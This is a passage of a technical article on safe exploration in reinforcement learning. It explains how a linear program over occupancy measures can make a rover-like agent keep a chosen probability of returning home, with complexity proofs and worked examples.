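# Linear programs for exploration that must keep a way back, and what they guarantee

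## Why exploration needs a way back, and the terms used

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn how to act from the rewards their actions bring. An agent that does not know its surroundings has to try things to learn, and it cannot undo some of what it tries. For example, engineers designed the Mars Science Laboratory rover to stay upright on a slope of 45 degrees, but it can climb only about 5 degrees before its wheels slip, so it can drive down into many places that it cannot drive out of. An operator on Earth cannot catch every such mistake, because with a signal delay of 16.6 minutes, a rover at top speed covers about 20 metres before new instructions reach it.

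These figures come from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), in which Moldovan and Abbeel simulated such a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre stretch of real Martian terrain. An ordinary exploration method quickly got the rover stuck in a crater. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let it explore only in ways that left it a good enough chance of getting back, and they used a linear program to find the best of those ways. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

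"Good enough" is the right standard, because requiring a guaranteed return would often rule out exploring. In June 2004, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced in *Mars Rovers Continue Unique Exploration of Mars* that the rover Opportunity would enter a crater from which it might never get out. NASA had judged that the likely scientific value outweighed the risk. An explorer needs a way to set the acceptable risk in advance and then stay within it.

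### The model and its vocabulary

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s'|s,a) of landing in state s' afterwards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. For the simulated rover, a state is a 20-metre square of ground and an action is an attempt to drive to a neighbouring square. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s.

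A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. This can be read as a run that continues after each step with probability γ and stops with probability 1−γ, so the agent collects the reward of step t only if the run lasts that long. That reading matters more here than the one in most textbooks, a preference for early reward. Moldovan and Abbeel treat the stop as a recall, when somebody calls the agent home, perhaps because fuel is low. The recall time T equals t with probability (1−γ)γ^t, and its average is γ/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.999, their setting for Mars, the rover explores for 999 steps on average. They chose a random recall time for convenience, and their method also works with a fixed one.

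The agent must be able to return to a home state. It follows an outbound policy while exploring and switches to a return policy when it is recalled. A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which no policy leads home. An agent in a trap may still function, as when a rover that cannot leave a crater keeps driving and taking measurements for years.

### Exploration bonuses and the assumption behind them

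Most exploration methods add a bonus ξ(s,a) to the reward of actions whose effects the agent does not yet know well, so that it tries them more. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is a clear example. The agent starts with an optimistic model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where rewards stay that high. It computes the best policy for this model, follows it for a set number of steps and records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the optimistic assumption for that state and action with the observed frequencies and plans again.

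The proof that this works relies on the fact that an optimal policy for the optimistic model either earns nearly the best possible reward in the real environment or has a fair chance of reaching something still unknown. Because there is a finite amount to learn, the second case can occur only a limited number of times, and the total number of steps spent learning grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

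The "often enough" condition causes a problem because the agent has to keep returning to a state to try its actions and learn which is best by comparing them. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results "primarily interesting" where every state is reachable from every other, though they do not formally exclude environments with transitions that cannot be reversed. The bonus does not account for whether the agent can return. It is largest where the agent knows least, which can include the far side of a cliff edge.

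Moldovan and Abbeel write that the efficiency guarantees cease to hold when this assumption fails. More exactly, some of them still hold but tell us little, because the standard of comparison can be very low when the agent can get trapped. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) compares the learner with what a policy achieves from that policy's worst starting state, which extends the paper's long-run average results to environments where some moves can't be undone. If that state is a trap with no reward, any learner meets the standard. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) uses a definition under which a learner makes a mistake at each step where its policy is clearly worse than the best one available from its current state. At the bottom of a crater, even the best policy may achieve very little, so falling in adds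 at most a few mistakes, and the agent can avoid making any more.

A stricter standard would count all the reward lost through an irreversible mistake, but no algorithm can meet it without help. Osband and Van Roy (2016) prove this with a three-state example in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*. From the start, each of two actions leads permanently to a different state, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it chooses, the agent loses on average half the reward it could have had. It therefore needs a source of knowledge other than trial. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent consult a mentor in unfamiliar states, while Moldovan and Abbeel use prior beliefs and sensing at a distance.

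The problem also affects newer algorithms and arises outside toy proofs. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table without anyone resetting the scene. As they moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. When they added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch falling objects, the share was zero, although objects left the table just as often. In a separate navigation task, methods with built-in safety constraints also got trapped, so a constraint prevents trapping only if it limits the right quantity.

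### Three meanings of "ergodic"

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The word has a different meaning in probability theory. Fixing the policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain as ergodic if every state is reachable from every other and the chain does not settle into a fixed cycle.

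Definitions of an "ergodic" MDP differ in which policies must connect the states. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, call an MDP "ergodic" if every policy connects all the states, and "communicating" if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" for what Bartlett and Tewari call "communicating", which is a far weaker condition. For example, suppose a rover can stay put or travel in either direction between two squares. A policy of always staying put never connects the squares, so the MDP is communicating but not ergodic in Bartlett and Tewari's sense. If the rover can also fall into a crater it cannot leave, the MDP is not even communicating. Learning theory has moved towards the weaker condition, although the analysis is harder. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*,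 found that the least loss a learner must accept has a much more complicated form in communicating MDPs than in those that meet the stricter condition.

The third meaning concerns rewards, and it matters for any safety figure that is an average. A reward process is ergodic if the average along one long run equals the average over many runs. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take either a short route, with a 1 per cent chance of destruction per trip, or a longer, safe one. The short route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the longer one earns 80. But a robot that always takes the short route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing after that.

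### Beliefs and the average model

An agent that must avoid falls has to estimate what the ground ahead is like before moving onto it. Its belief β is a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The simulated rover starts with a belief based on orbital height measurements, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and refines it by measuring the surrounding heights from a distance. A belief can treat unknowns as correlated. The height of one square affects every move into or out of it, so measuring that square gives information about all of those moves. Moldovan and Abbeel consider such correlations usually necessary, since the agent must learn about a move before making it.

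Planning with a whole distribution of environments is hard. One simplification is to replace the distribution with the average model p, the single MDP whose transition probabilities are averages under the belief β: p(s'|s,a) = E_β[P(s'|s,a)]. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simplest test world, each square has a height from 1 to 5, all equally likely until the agent sees it, and the agent can step up by at most one level. Suppose the way home leads from a square of height 3 onto an unseen one. The step works if the unseen height is 4 or less, so its probability in the average model is 0.8.

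The probability of 0.8 is not correct for any environment the agent could be in. The step always works in four cases out of five and never works in the fifth. A planner using the average model will assume that it can retry a failed step with a fresh 80 per cent chance each time, so it will overestimate its chance of getting back. For this reason, Moldovan and Abbeel add an uncertainty penalty to the average model before relying on it.

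### The occupancy measure

The last term turns planning into a linear program. For a given policy, the occupancy measure x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

x(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A rover has only two states, the rim of a crater, which is home, and the crater floor, which is a trap. On the rim it can survey, which keeps it there, or descend. On the floor it can only drill, which keeps it there. The discount factor is γ = 0.8, and the policy is to descend with probability 1/4 at each step on the rim. The rover starts on the rim and is still there at step t with probability 0.75^t. Multiplying by γ^t gives 0.6^t, which sums over all t to 1/(1−0.6) = 2.5 discounted visits to the rim. A quarter of those visits are descents, so x(rim, descend) = 0.625 and x(rim, survey) = 1.875. All the entries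 of x must sum to 1/(1−γ) = 5, so x(floor, drill) = 2.5.

Multiplying a place's entry by 1−γ gives the probability that the rover is there when it is recalled. For the rim, this is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) includes this factor in its definition, so its entries sum to 1. Other policies for the same rover compare as follows.

| Chance of descending at each step on the rim | Survey | Descend | Drill | Chance that recall finds the rover on the rim |
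|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1/6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1/4 | 1.875 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

Even the rover that descends at once has a 0.2 chance of being on the rim, because recall may come before its first move.

If each use of action a in state s is worth f(s,a), the expected discounted total is a weighted sum of these entries, Σ x(s,a)·f(s,a). This follows from exchanging the sum over time with the expectation and then grouping the terms by state and action. For example, if a survey is worth 1, a drilling 4 and a descent 0, the expected discounted total for the policy in the second row is 2.5 + 4 × 2 = 10.5.

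The total is not linear in the policy itself. The second row's entries are exactly halfway between those of the first and last rows, and its earnings of 10.5 are halfway between those policies' earnings of 5 and 16. But its chance of descending is 1/6, while the halfway value is 1/2. It therefore helps to plan in terms of the occupancies x, because averaging them also averages the earnings, which is not generally true of action probabilities.

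For that, a planner must know which tables of non-negative numbers belong to some policy. A table does if it satisfies one linear equation per state: visits to the state equal the starts there plus γ times the arrivals from the previous step. For the 1/4 policy, the equation holds at the rim, where 2.5 = 1 + 0.8 × 1.875, and at the floor, where 2.5 = 0.8 × (0.625 + 2.5). Milosevic and Scherf give the general equations and show how to recover the policy from the numbers by division; here, 0.625/2.5 = 1/4. Because the objective and the conditions are linear, finding the best policy is a linear program. An exploration bonus changes only the objective's weights, from r(s,a) to r(s,a) + ξ(s,a).

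A safety requirement can be added to the program in the same way. Requiring the rover to have at least a 0.6 probability of being on the rim when it is recalled adds one inequality, 0.2 × [x(rim, survey) + x(rim, descend)] ≥ 0.6. Drilling earns the highest reward, so the optimal policy sends the rover down as often as this inequality permits. This is the 1/6 policy in the second row.

Six runs in ten will then end at home, if recall times are random as assumed. In the other four, the rover goes down at some point, and from that step on its chance of return is zero, whatever figure the program gives. The example also makes the problem easier by assuming the planner knows for certain that the floor is a trap. Anyone who wants to use such a program on a real machine would need to know what it computes when the dynamics are uncertain and a penalised average model replaces the belief, and what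 its safety number means for a single run of one rover on ground that may not match the belief.

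## Stating the return requirement

In the crater example, the rover could get home only if it was already there when it was recalled, so limiting its chance of being elsewhere was enough. Most explorers will be away from home when they are recalled but still able to get back, so the requirement must cover the journey home as well as its starting point.

### The definition

Moldovan and Abbeel combine the two in one inequality. Write s₀ for home, π_o for the outbound policy, π_r for the return policy and S_T for the state in which recall finds the agent. The outbound policy π_o is δ-safe if there is some return policy π_r for which

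E_β E[ Pr(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T under π_r) ] ≥ δ.

The innermost term is the probability that the agent ever gets home from a given state in a given environment. The inner expectation averages this probability over the recall time and everything that can happen in that environment before recall. The outer expectation, E_β, averages over the environments the agent might be in. The safety level δ is the lowest value of this overall average that the user will accept.

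The single number is thus an average over the environment, the outbound run (including any random choices the policy makes), the recall time and the return leg. Any one of them can account for all the failures, as these four policies show.

| Source of the failures | A policy with a return probability of about 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Environment | The way back is open in nine of ten equally likely environments and blocked in the tenth. |
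| Outbound run | The agent knows the environment, but one run in ten slides into a trap at the start. |
| Recall time | With γ = 0.99, the rover always drives into a trap at step 230, but recall comes before that in 90 per cent of runs. |
| Return leg | The rover always stops at the same spot, and the climb home from there succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise strands it. |

All four have the same safety level, but they would mean very different things to the owner of a single rover. Because the safety level also averages over recall times, a policy that is certain to drive the rover into an inescapable crater at step 3,911 still passes with the Mars setting of γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.98, since the rover is recalled before then in 98 per cent of runs.

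The expectations are nested because the outward and return legs take place in the same environment. Suppose a rover can cross a ridge in both directions in half of the possible environments, and in neither direction in the other half. If it tries to cross, it reaches the far side only in environments where it can also cross back, so it always gets home. A planner that drew a new environment for the return leg would calculate its chance of getting home as 0.75.

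The definition doesn't limit how long the return may take. If the agent can get from any state to any other in every possible environment, then every outbound policy is δ-safe for every δ. A return policy that picks its actions at random is enough, because in a finite environment of this kind it will eventually reach home with probability 1. That could take a very long time, and Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version in which the agent must be able to return within a set number of steps.

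### Three simpler requirements that fail

This requirement is complicated. Moldovan and Abbeel settle on it after rejecting three simpler conditions, each with a small example.

The most obvious way to state the return requirement is to list the safe states and actions and forbid the rest. In one example, the agent starts at S, and action a takes it to B. From B, action b takes it back to S. Action a takes it to F, from which it can return to S, with probability 0.8, and to a trap, E, with probability 0.2. Action c leaves it at B with probability 0.9 and takes it to E with probability 0.1. Under one policy, the agent goes to B, tries to visit F once, and, if it reaches F, returns to S and then moves between S and B forever. Under another, it goes to B and repeats c, so it eventually ends up in E. With γ = 0.99, the return probability is about 0.80 for the first policy and 0.10 for the second.

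Both policies take action a at S and pass through B, so safety can't be judged from that action or state alone. It depends on how often the agent takes each risk, which is determined by the whole policy. Forbidding every action that might lead to E would rule out any visit to F, but permitting them all would allow the agent to repeat c.

Lists of safe states are useful, but only when an expert already knows which states are safe. In an earlier version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter, for which experienced pilots can specify ranges of pitch, roll, position and speed from which it would land safely if its controls shut down. Their later method can also limit the probability of leaving such a set. For a rover on unfamiliar ground, however, no expert can supply the list.

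A weaker condition would require only that a way home exist in each possible environment, not that it be the same one. Suppose the agent moves from S to B, and the way back from B leads through either U or L, with equal probability. The other route is a dead end. A return policy exists in both environments, so this condition holds with certainty. But the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it must choose one policy for both. If that policy picks U with probability q, the agent's chance of getting home from B is ½·q + ½·(1−q), which is ½ whatever q is. The definition therefore puts "there is some return policy" outside the average over environments.

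The third candidate keeps the definition but evaluates it in the average model. Moldovan and Abbeel show that this can fail with two equally likely environments of three states each, where the same policy is unsafe under the belief but safe in the average model. The earlier example of stepping onto an unseen square, where the true chance of success is 0.8, shows why. In the average model each retry is independent, so three attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and unlimited attempts with probability 1. The policy therefore passes at any safety level.

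The error also showed up in Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation. When they imposed the constraint on the average model alone, at a level of 0.98, the rover explored as poorly as it did with no safety constraint.

### What an agent that learns could gain

In each state, the return policy in the definition chooses actions with the same probabilities, regardless of which environment the agent is in or what it has seen on the way. A real agent could do better by adapting its actions to what it has seen.

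How much better a learning policy does than a fixed one depends on whether the information arrives before the irreversible choice. Learning doesn't help at the fork between U and L, because the rover finds out which route is a dead end only by taking it. Suppose, though, that next to B there is a small hill that the rover can climb only in the environment where U leads home, and from which it can only drive back to B. A learning rover can try the hill once and then take the right route, so it always gets home. A fixed return policy may also send the rover up the hill, but back at B the rover chooses with the same probabilities as before, so its chance of getting home is still ½.

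Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study policies that can learn in this way. In their model, one environment is drawn at random from a finite list before the start and then stays fixed. In their card game example, a deck holds two copies of one card and one of another, and the player must name the duplicated card. A player who sees a single card and names it is right two times in three. A player who can keep drawing, with the deck unchanged each time, can bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired, but never to exactly 1, because any finite number of draws may mislead. A player whose rule depends only on the latest card gains nothing from the extra draws and still wins two times in three if both decks are equally likely.

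Learning here is ordinary Bayesian updating. If the player is initially 75 per cent confident that card 2 is the duplicate, drawing a card 2 raises this to 6/7, or about 86 per cent, and drawing a card 1 lowers it to 60 per cent. Similarly, a rover that has failed twice to climb a slope should no longer consider it an open question whether it can climb that slope.

It is less clear that planners can realise this gain. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) look for a single policy that depends only on the current state and time step and maximises the average reward over a weighted list of models. They accept that a policy with memory could in principle earn more, but in their experiments their algorithm's policies did better than the policies with memory that existing algorithms produced. They also point out that being in a state is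 evidence about the environment, because the state is easier to reach in some environments than in others. In the rover example, reaching the far side of the ridge shows that the ridge is passable.

Using a fixed return policy makes the safety requirement conservative. The best fixed policy can do no better than the best learning policy, which can do no better than an agent that is told which environment it is in. At the fork with the hill, the three values are ½, 1 and 1, and without the hill they are ½, ½ and 1. An outbound policy that is δ-safe with a fixed return policy is therefore at least as safe for an agent that learns well on the way home. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulations, the agent updates its belief and replans after every step, but the definition does not account in advance for what it will learn.

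### How hard the requirement is to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the requirement is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

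The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three literals. A literal is a true-or-false variable, such as U₁, or its negation, "not U₁". A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause hold. Moldovan and Abbeel turn any such formula into an exploration problem as follows.

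1. Create a home state D, a state S, and three states for each clause, one for each of its literals.
2. Let the agent move from D to S, from S to any of the three states of the first clause, from there to any state of the second clause, and so on. From the last clause it can move to D. It can also stay where it is.
3. Make a move out of a literal's state succeed only if that literal is true. Moves out of S and D always succeed. A state whose literal is false is therefore a trap.
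4. Let the belief be that all assignments of truth values are equally likely. Each assignment is one possible environment.
5. Consider the outbound policy that goes from D to S and waits there. Any recall after the first step finds the agent at S.
6. To get home from S, the agent has to pass through one true literal in every clause. Some environment allows this if and only if some assignment makes the whole formula true.

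The agent's chance of getting home from S is thus above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so any fast method for checking whether that chance is above zero would also solve 3SAT quickly.

The proof establishes a narrower result than the theorem it supports. The theorem is about whether any δ-safe policy exists, while the proof is about whether one given policy is δ-safe. In this construction a safe policy always exists, because the agent can stay at home forever. The two questions become the same if the agent has to leave home at the first step. The proof also omits recall at step 0, when the agent is still at home, which would add 1−γ to its return probability.

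A bigger limitation is that the proof is about whether the agent has any chance of return, however small. If only one assignment satisfies the formula, the agent gets home only in the environment that matches it, which with 20 variables has a weight of about one in a million. The return probability from S is also never more than ½, because the route home relies on at least one literal, and every literal is false in half of the environments. These instances are therefore easy to decide at δ = 0.98, since the answer is "unsafe" for every formula.

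Deciding exactly whether the return probability can reach 0.98 is also NP-hard. The proof adds one environment in which every move succeeds and gives it a weight just under 0.98, so the total return probability reaches 0.98 only if the formula contributes the remainder. But that remainder can be less than a millionth, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.9799999 doesn't matter in practice for a rover. The practical question is whether it is hard to tell a good return probability from one that is clearly too low.

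A result about averages over several MDPs helps to answer this question. Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, considers a list of MDPs that share the same states, actions and number of steps but differ in their transitions, rewards and starting states. The task is to find the one policy with the highest average reward over the list, where the policy depends only on the current state and the step number. Brown turns each clause of a 3SAT formula into six MDPs, one for each order of its three literals. The agent starts at the first literal's variable and sets it to true or false. If this makes the literal true, the agent gets a reward of 1 and stops. Otherwise, it moves on to the next literal, and it gets no reward if all three literals fail.

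If the formula has a solution, a policy that follows it earns 1 in every MDP. Guessing at random earns 7/8 on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its literals are false. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably beat 7/8 by any fixed margin, even for formulas that have a solution. Brown concludes that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of 7/8 + ε of the best average, for any ε > 0 and any horizon of at least three steps.

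This argument is sound for policies that depend only on the state. For policies that also depend on the step number, it has a gap at a horizon of three, because such a policy can give one variable different values at different steps. If every clause has either three plain variables or three negated ones, a policy that sets every variable to true at the first step and to false at the second earns 1 in every MDP, yet some formulas of this kind have no solution.

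Placing all the variables in a single line, with one MDP per clause, closes the gap. In each MDP, the agent starts at the same end and passes every variable once, in the same order. It leaves the line as soon as it makes one of that clause's literals true, and if it reaches the far end without doing so, it is stuck. Each variable has its own step, so seeing the step number makes no difference. Memory makes no difference either, because the agent sees the same sequence of states in every MDP until it leaves the line.

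If the exit leads home, the average reward becomes the average probability of return, over a belief with one equally likely environment per clause. The best return policy achieves 1 if the formula has a solution, and it is NP-hard to tell this case from one in which no return policy does better than about 7/8. Checking a safety level of 0.98 is therefore hard even when the best achievable average is known to be either 1 or below 0.88, and it stays hard for an agent that can learn.

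The difficulty depends partly on the number of environments. Bordais and Raskin show that deciding whether a learning agent can succeed with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 is PSPACE-complete in general, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For any fixed number of environments, it takes only polynomial time. This helps little with a rover, because 20 unseen squares with five possible heights each already give about 95 trillion environments.

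Raskin and Sankur prove in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) that when the required probability can be below 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether one strategy can reach a target with that probability in every environment, even if there are only two. Bordais and Raskin similarly show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the best average over two environments to whatever precision the user chooses. Here too, the differences that make the problem hard can be extremely small.

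Planning would be no easier if the agent needed a good chance of return in the worst environment instead of on average. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study the worst-case problem over a fixed number of steps. For policies that see only the state and the time, they find it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. When the chance of return is averaged over environments, some policy without random choices is always optimal, and a computer can check such a policy quickly. In the worst-case problem, the agent may have to randomise, and the probabilities it needs are harder to determine.

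### Which approximations widen the set of policies and which narrow it

Planners can't expect to check the return requirement exactly, so they have to approximate it, and it matters whether the approximation permits more solutions or fewer. In optimisation, a relaxation enlarges the set of permitted solutions. One step in the development of this method is a relaxation in that sense, but it would be misleading to use the word for another step.

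Moldovan and Abbeel relaxed the requirement from certain return to average return. In the earlier version of their paper, they let the agent make a move only if what it already knew about the terrain guaranteed a way back. It could reconsider a forbidden move once it had seen more of the map. This worked in a grid world where the agent could see the exact heights of neighbouring squares. On the simulated Martian terrain, where every height estimate has some error, exploration at a safety level δ of 1 was impossible. Lowering δ to 0.98 permits every policy that certain return would permit, and many others. At δ = 1 the two requirements are equivalent, since an average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every environment with positive weight has a return probability of 1.

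The penalised program tightens the return requirement rather than relaxing it. It uses what Moldovan and Abbeel call a "stricter, but now tractable" constraint, which evaluates the policy in the average model and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Every policy that meets this constraint is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies do not meet it. The constraint can even exclude policies that are certain to return. For example, the rover that tries to cross the ridge always returns, but its policy is penalised because the outcome of the attempt is uncertain.

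Without the penalty, the average model can overestimate or underestimate the chance of return, so using it neither relaxes nor restricts the true requirement. Retries lead to overestimates, as with the step that appears to succeed eventually. For an underestimate, suppose the way home consists of two climbs, a failed climb strands the rover, and both climbs work in half of the environments while neither works in the other half. The true chance of return is ½, but the average model treats the climbs as independent and gives ¼.

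| Constraint on the outbound policy | If a policy meets it | If a policy fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain return | It is δ-safe for every δ. | It may still be δ-safe. |
| Average return of at least δ | It is δ-safe. | It is not δ-safe. |
| Average model without a penalty | It may be unsafe. | It may still be δ-safe. |
| Penalised program | It is δ-safe. | It may still be δ-safe. |

Under the stricter constraint, the agent may miss the best safe way to explore. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this acceptable because exploration bonuses are approximate answers to other NP-hard problems, so existing methods already did not guarantee the best exploration. This loss does not arise when the agent knows the dynamics, because there is then only one environment to average over and a linear program can impose the return requirement exactly.

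## Building the linear program when the dynamics are known

Even in a single known environment, the return requirement involves two unknown policies, one for the way out and one for the way back. Moldovan and Abbeel find the return policy first, then treat its success rates as fixed numbers when finding the outbound policy.

### Step one: the best chance of getting home from each state

Let v*(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching home that any return policy can achieve from state s. To compute it, Moldovan and Abbeel make home absorbing, meaning that the process ends when the agent arrives, and give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. Each run then earns 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward equals the probability of return. If the process continued after arrival, the agent could earn more by leaving home and coming back.

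The values satisfy these equations:

v*(home) = 1

v*(s) = max_a Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·v*(s') for every other state s

The equations have no discount factor because the definition puts no time limit on the return, so they can have more than one solution. In a trap where the agent can only stay put, the equation is v = v, which every number satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest nonnegative one. A linear program finds it by minimising Σ v(s) subject to v(home) = 1, v(s) ≥ 0 and v(s) ≥ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)·v(s') for every action at every other state.

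Another method is to start with 1 at home and 0 everywhere else and apply the equations repeatedly. After k rounds, each state's value is the best chance of getting home from it within k moves, and these values rise towards v*. Stopping after H rounds gives the stricter requirement that the agent get home within H moves. Starting from 1 everywhere would give the wrong answer, because the trap would keep its value of 1 and appear safe.

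Reading off the return policy needs similar care. An action that leaves the agent where it is always attains the maximum, because the next state's value is still v*(s), but an agent that keeps choosing it never gets home. The return policy should choose a maximizing action that has some chance of reducing the number of maximizing moves still needed to reach home.

If a rover climbs a slope with probability 0.8 at each attempt and otherwise stays at the foot, v* at the foot is 1. This is correct, unlike in the case of the unseen square, because the attempts are independent.

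### Step two: the best outbound policy

The return requirement depends on where recall finds the agent. As in the crater example, the probability that this is state s is 1−γ times the discounted visits to s:

Pr(S_T = s) = Σ_t (1−γ)γ^t · Pr(S_t = s) = (1−γ) Σ_a x(s,a).

The first equality adds up the possible recall times, and the second follows from the definition of the occupancy measure. If the agent gets home from s with probability v(s), its overall chance of return is

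(1−γ) Σ x(s,a)·v(s), summed over all states and actions.

Moldovan and Abbeel describe this as replacing a single reward of v(S_T) on recall with a reward of (1−γ)·v(s) at every step. The derivation is exact, so when the dynamics are known, the linear constraint is equivalent to the return requirement.

The derivation assumes that recall is equally likely at every step, whatever the agent is doing. If operators tend to recall the rover after steep climbs, because these use a lot of fuel, the planner has to include the fuel level in the state and let the chance of recall depend on it. If recall comes at a fixed time, the planner needs a separate set of unknowns for each time step, and the return constraint applies only to the last set.

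The planner can first compute v*(s), the highest probability of return from each state, and then solve for x. This keeps the constraint linear, because x(s,a)·v*(s) contains only one unknown. The return policy can be chosen separately because it affects only v, since exploration stops at recall and the journey home earns no reward. A single return policy is best from every state, because the best way home from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Since x has no negative entries, using v* gives every outbound policy its highest possible chance of return, so an outbound policy is δ-safe exactly when it meets the constraint with v*. If the agent also earned rewards on the way home, the planner could not separate the two steps this way, because a riskier route might be worth taking for what the agent could learn from it.

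The second step is the following linear program, where ξ(s,a) is the exploration bonus:

maximise Σ x(s,a)·[r(s,a) + ξ(s,a)]

subject to

- Σ_a x(s',a) = 1[s' = home] + γ Σ x(s,a)·p(s'|s,a) for every state s'
- (1−γ) Σ x(s,a)·v*(s) ≥ δ
- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The term 1[s' = home] is 1 for home and 0 for every other state, because the run starts at home. The program has one unknown for each action in each state, one equation for each state and one inequality for safety. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars grid of 50 by 100 squares gives 5,000 equations and, with up to eight neighbours per square, at most about 40,000 unknowns. If even the most cautious policy has a return probability below δ, the program has no solution. To find the highest possible safety level, the planner can drop the inequality and maximise its left-hand side instead.

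The outbound policy is π_o(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b). In states that the agent never visits, the denominator is 0 and the policy can choose any action. This policy produces the planned occupancies because, for a fixed policy and γ below 1, the flow equations have exactly one solution, and the planned x satisfies them.

This is the standard program for a constrained MDP, a problem in which one expected total is maximised while another stays above a bound. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) gives it in the same form, following Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook. The program considers only policies that depend on the current state, but allowing other policies would not improve the optimum. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) explains that for any policy, including one that uses the whole history,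 some randomised policy based on the current state has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and chance of return.

### A worked example: survey or pit

A rover at home can either survey, which earns 1 and keeps it at home, or enter a pit. It earns nothing for entering and can never leave, but it earns 10 at every step in the pit. Let γ = δ = 0.9, and suppose the rewards already include any exploration bonus.

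Step one gives v*(home) = 1 and v*(pit) = 0. Step two has three unknowns, x_survey, x_enter and x_pit, and three conditions besides non-negativity:

- Home: x_survey + x_enter = 1 + 0.9·x_survey
- Pit: x_pit = 0.9·(x_enter + x_pit)
- Return: 0.1·(x_survey + x_enter) ≥ 0.9

The two equations leave one free variable, x_enter. They give x_survey = 10 − 10·x_enter and x_pit = 9·x_enter, so the expected reward is 10 + 80·x_enter and the return probability is 1 − 0.9·x_enter. Since the reward increases with x_enter, the rover should enter the pit as often as the return constraint allows, which gives x_enter = 1/9, x_survey = 80/9 and x_pit = 1. The expected reward is then about 18.9, compared with 10 for surveying only.

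The rover makes 80/9 + 1/9 = 9 discounted visits to home, surveying on 80/9 of them and entering the pit on 1/9. The policy is therefore to enter the pit with probability (1/9)/9 = 1/81 at each step and otherwise survey. Other safety levels give the following results.

| Safety level δ | Chance of entering the pit at each step | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 1/441 | 11.8 |
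| 0.9 | 1/81 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 1/9 | 54.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 90 |

Each additional percentage point of safety lowers the expected reward by about 0.89. Most solvers return this rate with the solution, as the dual value of the safety constraint. The user can then see how a small change in δ would affect the expected reward without solving the program again. In larger problems the rate changes with δ, because different risks become worth taking.

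The pit is an extreme case because v* is 0 there. Suppose instead that the pit has a ramp the rover can try once. The ramp leads home with probability 0.6 and otherwise strands the rover where it earns nothing. Step one now gives v*(pit) = 0.6, and the return probability becomes 1 − 0.36·x_enter. The constraint permits x_enter up to 5/18, so the rover can enter with probability 1/27 at each step and earn about 32.2. The outbound policy never uses the ramp, but the ramp makes the pit less dangerous and triples the probability with which the rover can enter at each step.

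### Why the optimum randomises

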